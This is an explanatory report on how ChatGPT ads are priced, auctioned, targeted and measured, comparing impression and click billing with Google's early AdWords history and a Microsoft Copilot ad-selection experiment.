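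A large brand with a budget for trying new media fits that description, and OpenAI's first advertisers were large companies. They agreed to pay by the view, but that is weak evidence that they preferred it, because OpenAI offered no other pricing during the pilot.

Hybrid auctions also give advertisers a way to exploit the seller. Zhu and Wilbur (2009), in *Hybrid Advertising Auctions*, found that in a single round of their model, brand advertisers buy clicks and companies that want an immediate response buy impressions. This is the opposite of the usual advice, which Facebook gave its customers.

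The reason is that advertisers can influence their own CTR. Suppose a brand only wants people to see its name and values a thousand views at $50. The seller expects the brand's ad to have a CTR of 1%, so the brand bids $5 per click, beats A and owes $4 per click. It then runs an ad that gives people no reason to click. If the CTR drops to 0.1%, the brand gets a thousand views for $4. A company that wants clicks would instead buy impressions and make its ad as tempting as possible.

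In practice, the seller sees the low click-through rate (CTR) and adjusts. When Zhu and Wilbur modeled the auction as a repeated game, direct-response advertisers always bid per click, as the usual advice recommends, but brand advertisers could still profit by switching between per-click and per-impression bids. The published version, *Hybrid Advertising Auctions* (Zhu and Wilbur, 2011), concludes that a seller should consider an advertiser's past bids when predicting its CTR, because otherwise the seller loses revenue to this kind of strategy.

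The argument depends on how much control advertisers have over the number of clicks their ads get. Zhu and Wilbur cite an experiment in which banner ads with more than 15 words could get over twice as many clicks as those with fewer than six. A ChatGPT ad has a headline and a short description, so its advertiser has some of the same control.

No single billing unit is best for everybody. *Pricing Models for Online Advertising* models the seller and the advertiser as parties with different interests and identifies four factors that decide between impressions and clicks: the amount of uncertainty, the value of the advertising, the cost of showing ads to the wrong people, and how well the two sides' incentives match.

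### Click-bait, fake views and fake clicks

A misleading ad can attract many clicks from people who will never buy. Whether anyone gains depends on how the ad is billed and how quickly the price adjusts.

Suppose advertiser B makes $60 on each sale and 5% of its visitors buy, so a click is worth $3. At a click-through rate of 2%, a thousand impressions bring 20 visitors and one sale. If B then rewrites its ad to promise free boots and twice as many people click, a thousand impressions bring 40 visitors but still only one sale.

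At the old price of $2 per click, B now pays $80 for a sale worth $60, while the seller's revenue doubles. Each click is worth half as much to B, so its best response is to lower its bid to $1.50. Once the seller has raised its CTR estimate to 4%, B's score is again $0.06, its price falls to $1 per click and its bill returns to $40. The seller profits from click-bait only until B has lowered its bid and the seller has updated its CTR estimate.

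An advertiser that pays by the click has a reason to discourage clicks from people who won't buy. It can do this simply by showing the price in the ad, as the enchilada kit ad in OpenAI's sample screen does.

Under impression billing, B pays $40 and makes the same sales with either version of the ad. Promising free boots only raises the CTR. That could still appeal to an agency whose client judges it by clicks, especially if the client can't see how many visitors bought something. The people who click because of the promise lose in every case.

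Impression billing also gives the seller less reason to choose relevant ads. The seller earns the same $40 whether people find the ad useful or ignore it, at least until the advertiser stops buying or users get annoyed. A search engine that charges by the click earns nothing from an ad that everyone ignores. Even so, Google's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2004) warned investors that removing ads with low click rates could reduce the company's revenue in the near term.

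An advertiser that pays by the view also pays for fake views, which are impressions delivered to bots or counted although no person could have seen the ad. Paying by the click avoids that charge, but fake views can still hurt the advertiser by lowering its measured CTR. If bots doubled the impressions of B's ad alone, its measured CTR would fall to 1% and it would lose the position to A. If they doubled the impressions of both ads, both scores would fall by half and B would still win at $2 per click.

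Under click billing, the advertiser pays for each fake click. A competitor might click on B's ad to use up B's budget at $2 a click. Website owners in an advertising network may also have a motive to fake clicks, because the network shares its income with them. Google reported in its filing that it had been passing most of the fees from ads on partner sites to the sites' owners. ChatGPT ads appear in OpenAI's own product, which removes the website owner's motive but not the competitor's.

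Impression billing makes it profitable to fake views. Fake clicks don't increase the bill, but they make the ad look more successful than it is. If the seller switches to billing by click, faking clicks becomes profitable, so the seller has to check clicks much more carefully.

### How Google moved from impressions to clicks

Google's search ads also began with impression pricing. Its 2004 filing dates its first advertising programme, Premium Sponsorships, to the first quarter of 2000, although Search Engine Land dates the launch to August of that year. Google's sales staff sold these text ads, which appeared above the search results for chosen keywords. Buyers paid by the impression and received a guaranteed number of impressions over a fixed period, according to *When Small Is Better* in Dr. Dobb's.

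AdWords followed on 23 October 2000, after about a month of testing with some 350 advertisers. Anyone could create a text ad online without talking to a salesperson, and the ad appeared to the right of the search results. InternetNews' *Google Launches Self-Service Ad Program* (2000) reported CPMs of $10 to $15 and a minimum purchase of $50. Search Engine Land's *2000 In Review* points out that this version charged for impressions, unlike the AdWords that advertisers know today.

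A competitor, GoTo (later renamed Overture), was already auctioning clicks. It had introduced the idea in 1997 according to Edelman and colleagues, or 1998 according to Zhu and Wilbur. Each GoTo advertiser paid its own bid, which made prices unstable. If the three advertisers who value a click at $10, $4 and $2 compete for two positions, the $4 advertiser bids $2.01 to stay ahead of the $2 advertiser. The $10 advertiser then needs to bid only $2.02 for the top position, the $4 advertiser raises its bid to $2.03, and so on. Nobody can settle on a bid, and whoever has the fastest bidding software gains an advantage.

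Google (2002) responded on 20 February 2002 with a press release announcing AdWords Select, which charged by the click and ranked ads by a combination of click rate and bid. Its Discounter feature automatically reduced each price to the lowest amount necessary. Together, these were the main parts of the GSP auction. InternetNews' *Google Edges Closer to Overture Formula* (2002) described the change as an attempt to win over Overture's customers when many companies doubted the value of brand advertising and wanted measurable returns.

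Google phased out impression pricing gradually. InternetNews reported that Google would keep it as an option for AdWords, but Google stated in its 2004 filing that it had sold AdWords "exclusively" by the click from the first quarter of 2002. The old and new versions of AdWords may have overlapped for a while. Google charged by the impression for Premium Sponsorships until it closed the programme on 1 January 2004, by which time most of the programme's advertisers had switched to paying by the click. According to Edelman and colleagues, GSP auctions produced over 98% of Google's $6.14 billion in revenue in 2005.

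OpenAI's first months look similar in outline, but the details differ.

| | Google AdWords | ChatGPT ads |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | October 2000 | February 2026 |
| First price per thousand impressions | $10 to $15 | About $60, as reported |
| First minimum purchase | $50 | $200,000 |
| How advertisers first bought | Self-service | Directly from OpenAI |
| Time from launch to click billing | 16 months | Less than 3 months |

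The early ChatGPT programme had more in common with Premium Sponsorships, which Google's sales staff also sold by the impression. OpenAI later introduced self-service and click billing at about the same time, while Google did so more than a year apart. The prices are not directly comparable because a dollar bought considerably more in 2000.

Google also had to work out a better auction than its competitor's. By 2026, click auctions had been the normal way to sell search ads for two decades, and the theory behind them was public. OpenAI did not have to discover that charging by the click was workable, which may be why it moved much faster. It still had to build the system and collect enough data to predict click rates.

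Google started AdWords with impression pricing and soon replaced it, so OpenAI's first price list was a poor guide to its long-term plans. That history is less useful for predicting how much OpenAI will earn from click billing. Google changed the billing unit, the ranking and the way it set prices all at once in 2002, so its later success can't be credited to click billing alone. Google's users were also looking for a website to visit, and an ad could lead to the one they wanted, whereas ChatGPT users often already have their answer.

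## How OpenAI says ads are bought, chosen and billed

By October 2026, OpenAI was selling ChatGPT ads through an auction similar to the one Google introduced in 2002. The main difference from search advertising is that, before the auction, OpenAI's software interprets a whole conversation and decides which ads may compete. Nearly everything known about these steps comes from OpenAI's documents or press reports on its statements.

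### What the advertiser chooses

An advertiser starts by choosing an objective. In late October, OpenAI's help page for advertisers listed three.

| Objective | What the system looks for | What the advertiser pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Views (also called Reach) | Showings of the ad | Impressions |
| Clicks | Visits to the advertiser's page | Valid clicks |
| Conversions, with click billing (oCPC) | A chosen action, such as a purchase | Valid clicks |

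An oCPC campaign shows ads to users who are predicted to buy but charges for each click, so the shop still pays when the prediction is wrong. This may create a conflict of interest, because OpenAI earns more from a user who clicks on ten ads and buys nothing than from a user who clicks once and buys. The conflict is probably limited, since a shop that tracks its sales would eventually notice that its clicks weren't leading to purchases and lower its bid.

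OpenAI added oCPC at about the same time as product carousels, according to TechWyse's *OpenAI Adds oCPC Bidding, Product Carousels, and Mandatory AAM Deadline to ChatGPT*. Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S* had earlier reported that bidding by cost per action (CPA), such as a charge for each sale, was coming. The October help page mentions only impression and click billing, but refers advertisers to another page for more options in conversion campaigns. OpenAI's statement that most campaigns bid for clicks or outcomes therefore doesn't mean that those advertisers pay by the outcome.

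The help page does not define a "valid" click, but it does say that advertisers are not charged for visits by crawlers, which are programs that open landing pages to review ads. A crawler may follow an advertiser's tracking link, and the advertiser's analytics may then count a paid visit. A shop could therefore see 110 visits in its analytics and be billed for 100 clicks without any error by OpenAI.

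The advertiser also sets a maximum bid for each ad group, a set of ads within a campaign. The bid is a maximum CPM for Views and a maximum CPC for Clicks. OpenAI recommends starting at $3 to $5 per click, and Ads Manager may show whether a bid is likely to be competitive.

Neither the recommendation nor the indicator accounts for what a click is worth to the shop. If 2% of a shop's visitors buy and it makes $60 on each sale, a click is worth 0.02 × $60, or $1.20. In a second-price auction for a single position, the shop can safely bid $1.20. If it follows OpenAI's advice and bids $3, it could pay up to two and a half times what a click is worth.

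Advertisers can give each ad group context hints, which describe the conversations, topics or keywords for which their products may be relevant. A boot maker might write "choosing footwear for a long hike in wet weather". OpenAI says hints guide the matching but are not exact-match keywords and don't guarantee that an ad will appear in any particular conversation. The system also matches ads using their headline, description and landing page. OpenAI doesn't say how much weight it gives the hints relative to these.

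Advertisers may not have full control over that text either. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) describes a feature that lets OpenAI automatically modify headlines, resize images, translate text and adjust the web address an ad leads to. The stated purpose is to make ads more relevant, but a new headline could put the ad into different conversations. MediaPost expected the feature to unnerve some advertisers.

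### From a conversation to an ad

Suppose a user planning a five-day hike has told ChatGPT that they have wide feet and a budget of $150. ChatGPT suggests two pairs of boots, and the user asks, "Would those work in the rain?" The question doesn't contain the word "boots", so a system that used only the latest message would have little basis for choosing a relevant ad.

In October 2026, OpenAI described how it handles such requests, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains the steps. The system first turns the context of the conversation into search queries and embeddings. A query here might be "waterproof hiking boots wide fit". An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and texts about similar things get similar numbers.

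The system then searches approximate-neighbour indexes for ads with embeddings similar to the conversation's. This is faster than comparing the conversation with every ad, but it can miss a good match. The search has to be fast because the ad must be ready at about the same time as the answer.

A language model also interprets the chat and suggests candidate ads, which EconoTimes describes as a separate step from retrieval. This could help when the best ad isn't the most literal match. For the hiker, a model might suggest a waterproofing spray even though nobody has mentioned one.

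OpenAI then checks the candidate ads for eligibility, relevance and engagement. The engagement check presumably estimates how likely the user is to click, since a seller that charges by the click needs that estimate, but EconoTimes doesn't discuss this. Other filters apply policy and targeting rules, remove duplicate ads, and manage each campaign's budget and pacing (how quickly it spends its money). An ad that suits a conversation may therefore not appear if its campaign has spent its budget for the day.

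The remaining ads go to the auction. According to EconoTimes, a separate auction tool, not the language model, sets the placement and the price. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language-model "orchestrator" that interprets the conversation and runs auctions. The two accounts are consistent if the orchestrator calls the auction tool and the tool calculates the placement and price. Advertisers would have good reason to prefer that arrangement, because the case for bidding what a click is worth depends on a fixed pricing rule.

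After the auction, a final check can suppress an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late. Ads run on separate systems, so a late ad doesn't delay the answer. A separate model, rather than the advertiser or the model that answered the question, writes a neutral introduction for each placement.

When personalization is on, people who ask the same question can see different ads. If the hiker had asked about vegan recipes the week before, an ad for leather-free boots might be more likely to appear. OpenAI's *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT ads* says personalization depends on the user's country as well as their settings.

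### What OpenAI has not published about the auction

On its help page, OpenAI describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" that aims to maximize value for both advertisers and users. OpenAI has not published the weighting formula. In Google's early auctions, the weight was the ad's expected click-through rate. OpenAI's "relevance" could mean expected click-through rate, how well the ad suits the conversation, or a mixture of the two.

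The choice can change which advertiser wins. In an invented example, two advertisers compete for the ad space under a plan for a potluck dinner. A company selling an enchilada kit bids $3 per click, and its ad has an expected CTR of 1% and scores 0.9 out of 1 for how well it suits the conversation. A meal-delivery service bids $5 per click, and its ad has an expected CTR of 0.8% and a suitability score of 0.6.

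| Each bid multiplied by | Score of the kit | Score of the meal service | Winner | Price per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected CTR | 0.030 | 0.040 | Meal service | $3.75 |
| Suitability | 2.7 | 3.0 | Meal service | $4.50 |
| Expected CTR × suitability | 0.027 | 0.024 | Enchilada kit | $2.67 |

OpenAI could describe any of these formulas as a relevance-weighted second-price auction. Counting suitability as well as clicks would earn it slightly less in the short run. Per thousand impressions, the meal service would bring in $30 under the first formula (8 clicks at $3.75), while the enchilada kit would bring in about $27 under the last one (10 clicks at $2.67). OpenAI might accept the lower revenue if better ads kept more users from turning ads off.

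Without the formula, a losing advertiser can't easily tell why it lost. Under the last formula, the meal service could win by raising its bid above $5.63 or by improving its ad enough to lift its suitability score above 0.675. Under the first, a higher suitability score wouldn't help it win.

OpenAI also hasn't said whether it has a reserve price, the lowest price at which it will sell. This matters most when only one ad gets through the filters, because no second bid is left to set the price. If the enchilada kit were the only ad left and the reserve were $1 per click, its advertiser would pay $1 despite bidding $3. With no reserve, the advertiser could pay nothing.

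The help page also does not explain how OpenAI compares bids for impressions with bids for clicks. If OpenAI uses expected click-through rates to convert click bids into impression bids, as a hybrid auction does, those estimates would affect every advertiser's chance of winning, including those that pay by impression. Alternatively, the two kinds of campaign could compete in separate auctions.

MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI has tried putting several advertisers into one ad unit, in a small subset of its ads, and told advertisers it would sell these placements by second-price auction. This could make bidding harder. When a unit has more than one position, "second-price" doesn't specify what each advertiser pays, and under generalized second-price rules, bidding what a placement is worth to the advertiser isn't always the best strategy.

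### How this differs from a search campaign

A search query can state clearly what a person wants at that moment, but Mobile Dev Memo's *Understanding the privileged position of chatbot advertising* points out that queries are usually compressed. A conversation can include the details, though they may be spread over several messages.

*AdsWorldEngine* (Zuo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for placing ads in Microsoft's chatbot Copilot, gives a good example of this. A user asks for a beach holiday at Christmas, with temperatures above 28°C and a direct flight from Heathrow of at most 12 hours. After seeing some options, the user writes, "Anything not in the Caribbean." Simple keyword matching on that message could easily produce an ad for the Caribbean. Microsoft's software keeps the earlier requirements and searches for ads for beach holidays in the Indian Ocean, the Middle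 East and Africa.

The advertiser gives up some control in return. A search advertiser can bid more for "buy waterproof hiking boots" than for "hiking". In ChatGPT, the advertiser sets hints and a bid for each ad group, so a shop could bid high for a boots group and low for a socks group. But because hints are only a guide, OpenAI might still show the socks to someone choosing boots.

Advertisers also have limited ways to keep their ads out of particular conversations. OpenAI offers a tool called Negative Phrases only to "qualifying advertisers" with narrow placement requirements based on their own brand policies. Other advertisers rely on OpenAI's general safeguards and the wording of their hints and ads.

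Keywords also limit which ads a search engine can choose from, as Mobile Dev Memo notes. Without that limit, a travel insurer or a maker of rain jackets could compete for the hiker's attention even if it had never thought of bidding on boots. This gives OpenAI more potential bidders for each conversation, which should raise prices. It also makes it easier to show ads only loosely related to what the user wants, which people may click less often.

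Missing the top position also hurts an advertiser more in ChatGPT than in search. In search, an advertiser that narrowly misses it can still appear second and may get almost as many clicks. When ChatGPT shows a single advertiser, the runner-up gets no impressions from that conversation. A small change in a bid or relevance score could therefore make a campaign's traffic rise or fall sharply.

OpenAI has been loosening this format. Retailers can create "product feed" campaigns in bulk from their catalogues, and in August, Modern Retail's *OpenAI brings product carousels to ChatGPT ads* (2026) described a format that puts several products in one placement at the bottom of a conversation. The visual ads that OpenAI shows during image generation can appear before there is an answer.

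OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, posted on 16 September, announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let people who click on an ad start a conversation with an agent sponsored by a business. A click may therefore lead to a conversation instead of a website visit, and a shop that knows what a website visit is worth would have to value the conversation separately.

### Where advertisers can buy

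Advertisers can reach the same system by several routes. The first was buying directly from OpenAI. In a 5 May post, OpenAI named four large agency groups (Dentsu, Omnicom, Publicis and WPP) and five technology companies (Adobe, Criteo, Kargo, Pacvue and StackAdapt) that could also help businesses buy ads. The same post introduced Ads Manager, where a business can register, pay, set its budget and bids, upload ads and check the results without talking to a salesperson.

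In the summer, OpenAI was still building other ways to buy ads. PPC Land's *OpenAI builds ads sales org while merchant feed role stays unfilled* describes a chart that showed self-service buying in seven countries and listed resellers as "being designed right now. Not live yet."

On 10 September, Amazon began offering ChatGPT ads to selected US advertisers through Amazon DSP, its demand-side platform (software for buying ads across many websites and apps). Hale (2026) reported the agreement the next day in *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal*. *Amazon Owns the Buyer, OpenAI Owns the Moment* (Brinsa, 2026) names Delta Vacations as an early tester and calls the pilot a managed service, in which Amazon handles the campaigns for its clients. According to Brinsa, Amazon was the top retail advertiser in ChatGPT that spring and summer, although it barred OpenAI's assistant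 from crawling its shop.

Also in September, OpenAI announced integrations with HubSpot, which makes software for managing customer relationships, and Shopify, which runs online shops for merchants. Both bring ChatGPT ads into tools that smaller businesses already use.

In the autumn, OpenAI added Magnite and PubMatic, which connect advertisers with publishers' ad space. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* cites three people familiar with the deals. An OpenAI spokesperson later said the partnerships were designed to fit the way advertisers already manage campaigns (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Adds Magnite and PubMatic as ChatGPT Ad Buying Channels*, 2026).

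The spokesperson's and the sources' reasons are compatible, but unused space is better evidence about prices. If few advertisers compete for a conversation, the second-highest bid is likely to be low, and any reserve price matters more. Still, space can go unused either because there are too few advertisers or because there are plenty whose ads don't suit the conversation. New buying channels help with the second problem only if they bring in different kinds of advertisers.

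OpenAI controls delivery however an advertiser buys ads. In its May post, OpenAI says that partners support budgeting, bidding and creative work, while its own system "controls all delivery decisions". Reports on Amazon, Magnite and PubMatic describe the same division. This is unusual for automated ad buying, where the buyer's software often receives details of each available impression and decides whether to bid on it. With ChatGPT, the partner passes on the advertiser's settings and OpenAI does the matching, so partners don't receive users' conversations.

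Brinsa sees an accountability gap in this arrangement. If a campaign does badly, the advertiser will ask Amazon, which managed it, even though OpenAI chose the conversations where the ad ran. The concern is reasonable and also applies to agencies. A partner can change the bid, the hints or the ad and see whether the totals improve, but it can't look at the conversations to find out why the totals were poor.

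### An experiment in Microsoft Copilot

OpenAI has not published a test of how much its selection steps contribute to revenue. *AdsWorldEngine* describes a similar system that Microsoft has tested in Copilot. A model called the Opportunity Gate first checks whether a conversation is suitable for ads. If it is, a second model, the Orchestrator, writes one to three search queries, sends them to tools that find and rank ads, and selects three ads to show.

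Zuo and colleagues trained the gate on conversations that people had labelled as suitable or unsuitable for ads. In the final stage of training, the gate received a reward of 1 for each correct decision, −1 for withholding ads from a suitable conversation and −2 for showing them in an unsuitable one. If *p* is the probability that a conversation is suitable, the expected reward is 3*p* − 2 for showing ads and 1 − 2*p* for withholding them, so showing ads has the higher expected reward only if *p* is above 60%.

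In one of the paper's examples, a user asks which shade of concealer would suit them. An ordinary prompted model (GPT-5) classified the question as suitable for an ad. The human label was "no", because the user wanted advice that the chatbot could give directly, and the trained gate matched that label. Overall, the gate's false positive rate was 39% lower than GPT-5's, and it recognised just as many suitable conversations. OpenAI has its own eligibility checks but hasn't said how they would treat such a question.

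Before the live test, the researchers compared the ads the new system chose with those from Microsoft's existing one. The new system's ads scored 82% higher on relevance and 63% higher on diversity. However, the scores came from the same software that supplied the rewards during training, so the Orchestrator may have partly adapted to that software's quirks.

The live experiment is better evidence because it measured revenue. Over 20 days, the new system increased revenue per thousand (RPM) by 22% and ad coverage by 74%. The paper describes the experiment in only four sentences and doesn't report the number of users, the margin of error, the click rate or any measure of how people reacted to seeing more ads.

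It also doesn't specify what the "thousand" in revenue per thousand counts, which changes the meaning of the result. Suppose the old system showed ads with 100 of every 1,000 answers and earned $10 from them, or 10 cents per answer with ads. A 74% increase in coverage would mean showing ads with 174 of every 1,000 answers.

If RPM counts all answers, the new system earned $12.20 from those 174 answers, or about 7 cents each. Total revenue rose by 22%, but each answer with ads brought in 30% less than before. If RPM counts only answers with ads, each brought in 12.2 cents and total revenue more than doubled, to about $21. In search advertising, RPM usually means revenue per thousand searches, which favours the first reading. In that case, showing ads more often could account for the whole increase in revenue, even if the ads were no more valuable.

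Copilot's ad system and ChatGPT's both turn a conversation into search queries, retrieve ads and use a language model to help choose among them. The experiment suggests that changes in this software can noticeably affect revenue even if the billing stays the same. OpenAI's revenue per thousand views or answers could therefore have changed during 2026 for reasons unrelated to its move from charging for views to charging for clicks.

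The 22% figure doesn't apply to ChatGPT because it measures an improvement on Microsoft's previous system, and a seller whose software was already better would gain less from the same methods. Copilot also showed three ads at a time, and Microsoft trained the Orchestrator partly to avoid near-duplicates among them. That part of the training would not help a chatbot that shows a single ad.

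## What advertisers are told about their results

An advertiser in ChatGPT sees only the totals OpenAI gives it and what happens on its own website. In February 2026 those totals covered little more than views and clicks. They now include sales, but they don't show which conversations an ad appeared in or how many of the sales it caused. Microsoft, by contrast, could measure what its new ad system earned in Copilot because it sees every conversation, ad and click there.

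### From spreadsheets to a dashboard

In March, the first advertisers received their click and view counts in a weekly CSV spreadsheet, according to The Keyword's *OpenAI Tests Self-serve Ads Manager*. Search Engine Roundtable's *First ChatGPT Ads Share Little Data To Advertisers* (2026) quotes The Information's report that two executives at agencies whose clients advertise on ChatGPT could not yet prove the ads had led to "any measurable business outcomes". The ads may still have worked, but view and click counts could not have shown that.

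MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Need Performance Metrics Before OpenAI Goes Public* reported that OpenAI was preparing a conversion pixel, and quoted Adthena's marketing chief, Ashley Fletcher, as saying that not every test advertiser had it yet. On 5 May, OpenAI announced the pixel and a Conversions API, which lets a shop's server report sales to OpenAI. OpenAI said better measurement had been one of the most common requests during the pilot. Digiday reported that month that the API was still in development, so some advertisers may have had to wait for it.

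| Date in 2026 | What advertisers could newly learn |
|---|---|
| February and March | Total views and clicks |
| 5 May | Purchases, sign-ups and other actions after a click |
| Late July | App installs, through the measurement companies AppsFlyer and Adjust |
| 18 August | Conversions within a day of a view, without a click |
| 5 October | Results in the reports of a longer list of outside measurement companies |
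| December | How OpenAI's figures compare with Google Analytics (beta test) |

PPC Land gives the summer dates and reports that conversion-optimized campaigns began on 5 June. OpenAI's bidding software for those campaigns learns from the sales that advertisers report, so OpenAI needed the pixel for itself as well as for its customers.

Ads Manager now shows impressions, clicks, spend, CTR, average CPC, average CPM and conversions for each campaign, ad group and ad. OpenAI's *Measure Results* also lists breakdowns by device, country and platform, and return on ad spend (the sales revenue credited to the ads divided by their cost).

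The October announcement mainly added outside companies. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), Hightouch, Tealium and LiveRamp help advertisers send their sales data to OpenAI. Ten attribution companies, including Triple Whale, Northbeam and DV Rockerbox, can show ChatGPT ads alongside a shop's other advertising. Fospha, Measured and INCRMNTAL analyze more broadly how a company's marketing affects its sales.

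Measurement partners are only partly independent of OpenAI's figures. Most of the instructions in OpenAI's *Set up Measurement Partner Integrations* tell the advertiser to create a key that gives the partner access to the advertiser's Ads Manager account. A partner can check sales against the shop's records, but it presumably has to accept OpenAI's count of views.

### How a click is joined to a sale

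Suppose the hiker from the earlier example clicks an ad for waterproof boots. OpenAI adds a code called oppref to the web address of the shop's page, as OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement* explains. The pixel on the shop's website then saves the code in a cookie in the hiker's browser.

A week later, the hiker returns and buys the boots. The pixel sends OpenAI the order amount and the saved code. OpenAI uses the code to find the click, then checks whether the campaign counts purchases and whether this purchase falls within the attribution window, the longest gap between ad and sale for which the ad gets credit. If so, it adds one conversion to the campaign's total.

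The cookie lasts 30 days, according to OpenAI's *Measurement Pixel*, but browsers and users can delete it sooner. The pixel may also fail to load. With the Conversions API, the shop's server reports the sale without relying on the browser, but the shop must still have saved the oppref code and include it in the report. Many shops will use both, so they give each order an ID, and OpenAI ignores the second report with the same ID.

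Neither route helps if the hiker clicks on a phone and buys on a laptop, because the code stays on the phone. OpenAI offers advanced matching for such cases. The pixel turns details such as an email address into a hash, a fixed-length string, and the same address always produces the same string. OpenAI can presumably compare the hash with that of the address on a ChatGPT account, without receiving the address itself from the shop. On 17 August, OpenAI turned on automatic matching for existing website pixels unless the shop had opted out.

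OpenAI may also estimate conversions it can't trace. If it links 50 orders to clicks and its model attributes ten of the remaining orders to the ads, the report may show 60. PPC Land points out that OpenAI hasn't said what share of reported conversions is modelled or whether advertisers can tell modelled conversions from traced ones.

This measurement requires shops to tell OpenAI a lot about their customers. By default, the pixel treats visitors as having consented to it, so shops in countries that require prior consent have to change the setting.

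### What the captured traffic showed

A week before OpenAI announced the pixel, a security researcher who publishes as Buchodi described much of this process. The Searchless Journal's *ChatGPT Ads Attribution Revealed* dates the original post to 28 April. The researcher recorded the data passing between ChatGPT, the browser and a merchant's website. The ads arrived as separate units in the data stream that carries ChatGPT's response, with a chain of four encrypted tokens for tracking. A script on the merchant's site reported back to OpenAI.

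The tokens used Fernet, a standard encryption format. OpenAI's later documentation is consistent with this, since its sample oppref code begins with "gAAAAA", as Fernet tokens do.

Captured traffic is good evidence of what a browser sends and receives, and other researchers can repeat the test. But the traffic can't show what the encrypted tokens contain, which ads lost the auction, what the winner paid, or why OpenAI's system chose it. Sales that a shop's server reports through the Conversions API never pass through the browser, so they don't appear in the capture.

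The captured traffic can't rule out profiling of users across sessions, because OpenAI can combine past chats with the current one on its own servers. OpenAI says it does this when personalization is on. AI Beat (2026), commenting on the capture, saw no apparent profiling across sessions.

AI Beat's argument about who controls the data is more convincing. OpenAI shows the ad, hosts its image, tracks the click and counts the sale, so only OpenAI can follow the whole path from view to purchase. OpenAI also benefits when the results look good. A shop can check the later steps by counting the visitors who arrive with an oppref code and seeing what they buy. It can't check the number of views in a similar way, although that number determines its bill if it pays by the impression.

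### No list of searches

Google gives advertisers roughly the same totals for a search campaign as Ads Manager does. It also provides a search terms report, which lists what people typed before they saw the ad, with the clicks, cost and conversions for each search. Google leaves out searches that too few people made. ChatGPT has no equivalent, as Ertaş emphasises in *ChatGPT Ads Has No Search Terms Report*, an article from the marketing agency Webtures.

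In an invented example, a boot shop pays $3 each for 200 clicks and makes six sales, or $100 per sale. All six buyers were choosing new boots, but 80 of the clicks came from people who wanted to repair old ones. In a Google campaign, the shop could see which searches led to those clicks and exclude searches about repairs. The remaining 120 clicks would cost $360, or $60 per sale. In ChatGPT, the shop sees only the totals of 200 clicks and six sales.

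An advertiser that offers repairs could give them their own ad group and compare the totals, but hints are only a guide, so conversations about repairs could still end up in either group.

The missing information costs more under view billing, because the shop also pays for the conversations about repairs in which nobody clicks.

EMARKETER's *ChatGPT advertisers push for prompt-level reporting and stronger placement insights* quotes Zéa Hirsh, a media supervisor at the agency Collective Measures, who said their biggest concern was not seeing what users ask when the ads appear. *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026) reported in late November that OpenAI had no plans to provide this information. Advertisers also can't see the search queries that OpenAI's software writes from each conversation.

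OpenAI withholds the text of chats from advertisers for privacy reasons. People tell ChatGPT about their budgets, families and jobs, and a shop that received the text behind a click could connect it to the name and address the customer entered at checkout. OpenAI's Asad Awan, interviewed in *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*, also gave privacy as the reason OpenAI does the matching itself.

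The privacy argument against sharing conversations is strong, but it applies less to totals for the queries OpenAI's software writes from them. OpenAI could report that an ad appeared 500 times for "waterproof hiking boots" and leave out rare queries, as Google does. But queries drawn from long conversations are likely to be more specific than ordinary searches, so a privacy threshold might remove most of them and leave a report of little use.

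Outside checks are another way to reassure advertisers. Claire Holubowskyj of Enders Analysis, a research firm, told Digiday that because OpenAI won't share chats, external verification is "a requirement to prove effectiveness". In October, OpenAI announced that it was developing pilots with DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science (IAS), two companies that check online ads, to evaluate whether ads appear in suitable conversations. Only a handpicked group of advertisers would get the IAS reports at first, according to *ChatGPT Ads gains IAS brand safety measurement in closed pilot* (Rijo, 2026). These checks could reassure a brand that its ad isn't next to something offensive, but the boot shop wouldn't learn about the repairs from them.

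Website owners who don't advertise learn even less. Search Engine Journal compares their position to that of website owners in 2011, when Google began hiding the searches that led people to unpaid results. They can allow or block OpenAI's crawlers, but they need an ad account to use the tools for tracking sales.

### What counts as a view

OpenAI defines impressions as the number of times an ad was "shown". It doesn't say how much of the ad must be on screen, or for how long. Google's viewable standard for display ads specifies both.

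The difference could be large for a card below a long answer. Suppose a shop pays $6,000 for 100,000 impressions, and in 40% of them the user stops reading before reaching the card. The 60,000 impressions that users could have seen cost $100 per thousand instead of $60. If 600 people clicked, Ads Manager would show a CTR of 0.6%, although 1% of those who could see the ad clicked on it. The shop might then replace a good ad when the problem was its position.

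Some ads may never reach the page. *Ads in ChatGPT: reverse-engineering which ones get shown*, by Cloro, a company that collects chatbot data, describes a question about cleaning shoes for which OpenAI's servers sent an ad from the shoe company Wolf & Shepherd, but no card appeared in the answer. In another test, a card for the sales software JustCall was both sent and displayed. By the ordinary meaning of "shown", only the JustCall ad should count as an impression. Cloro can't confirm that OpenAI counts impressions this way, because its data doesn't include OpenAI's billing records.

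ChatGPT can also show ads to automated traffic. The marketing company Evertune ran more than 401,000 prompts on ChatGPT between 21 May and 8 June for *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*. At one ad per eight responses, a computer program counted about 50,000 ads. If OpenAI had billed all of them by the view at $25 per thousand, advertisers would have paid about $1,250.

That is a trivial amount for OpenAI, but Evertune's prompts covered only 12 product categories, and other companies also monitor ChatGPT automatically. Such monitoring could account for a noticeable share of a small advertiser's views in a popular category. OpenAI promises on its help page to charge only for "valid" clicks but doesn't say the same about impressions. It may well filter out automated views too, but the help page doesn't explain how.

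Reporting delays make a campaign harder to control while it is running. View and click counts update about every 15 minutes, but spending takes seven to eight hours to appear. A campaign with a maximum bid of $25 per thousand views that gets 20,000 views an hour would reach 140,000 views after seven hours. The advertiser could owe up to $3,500 by then, while Ads Manager might still show a spend of zero. A budget limit caps the bill, but the advertiser can't see the auction price in time to react to it.

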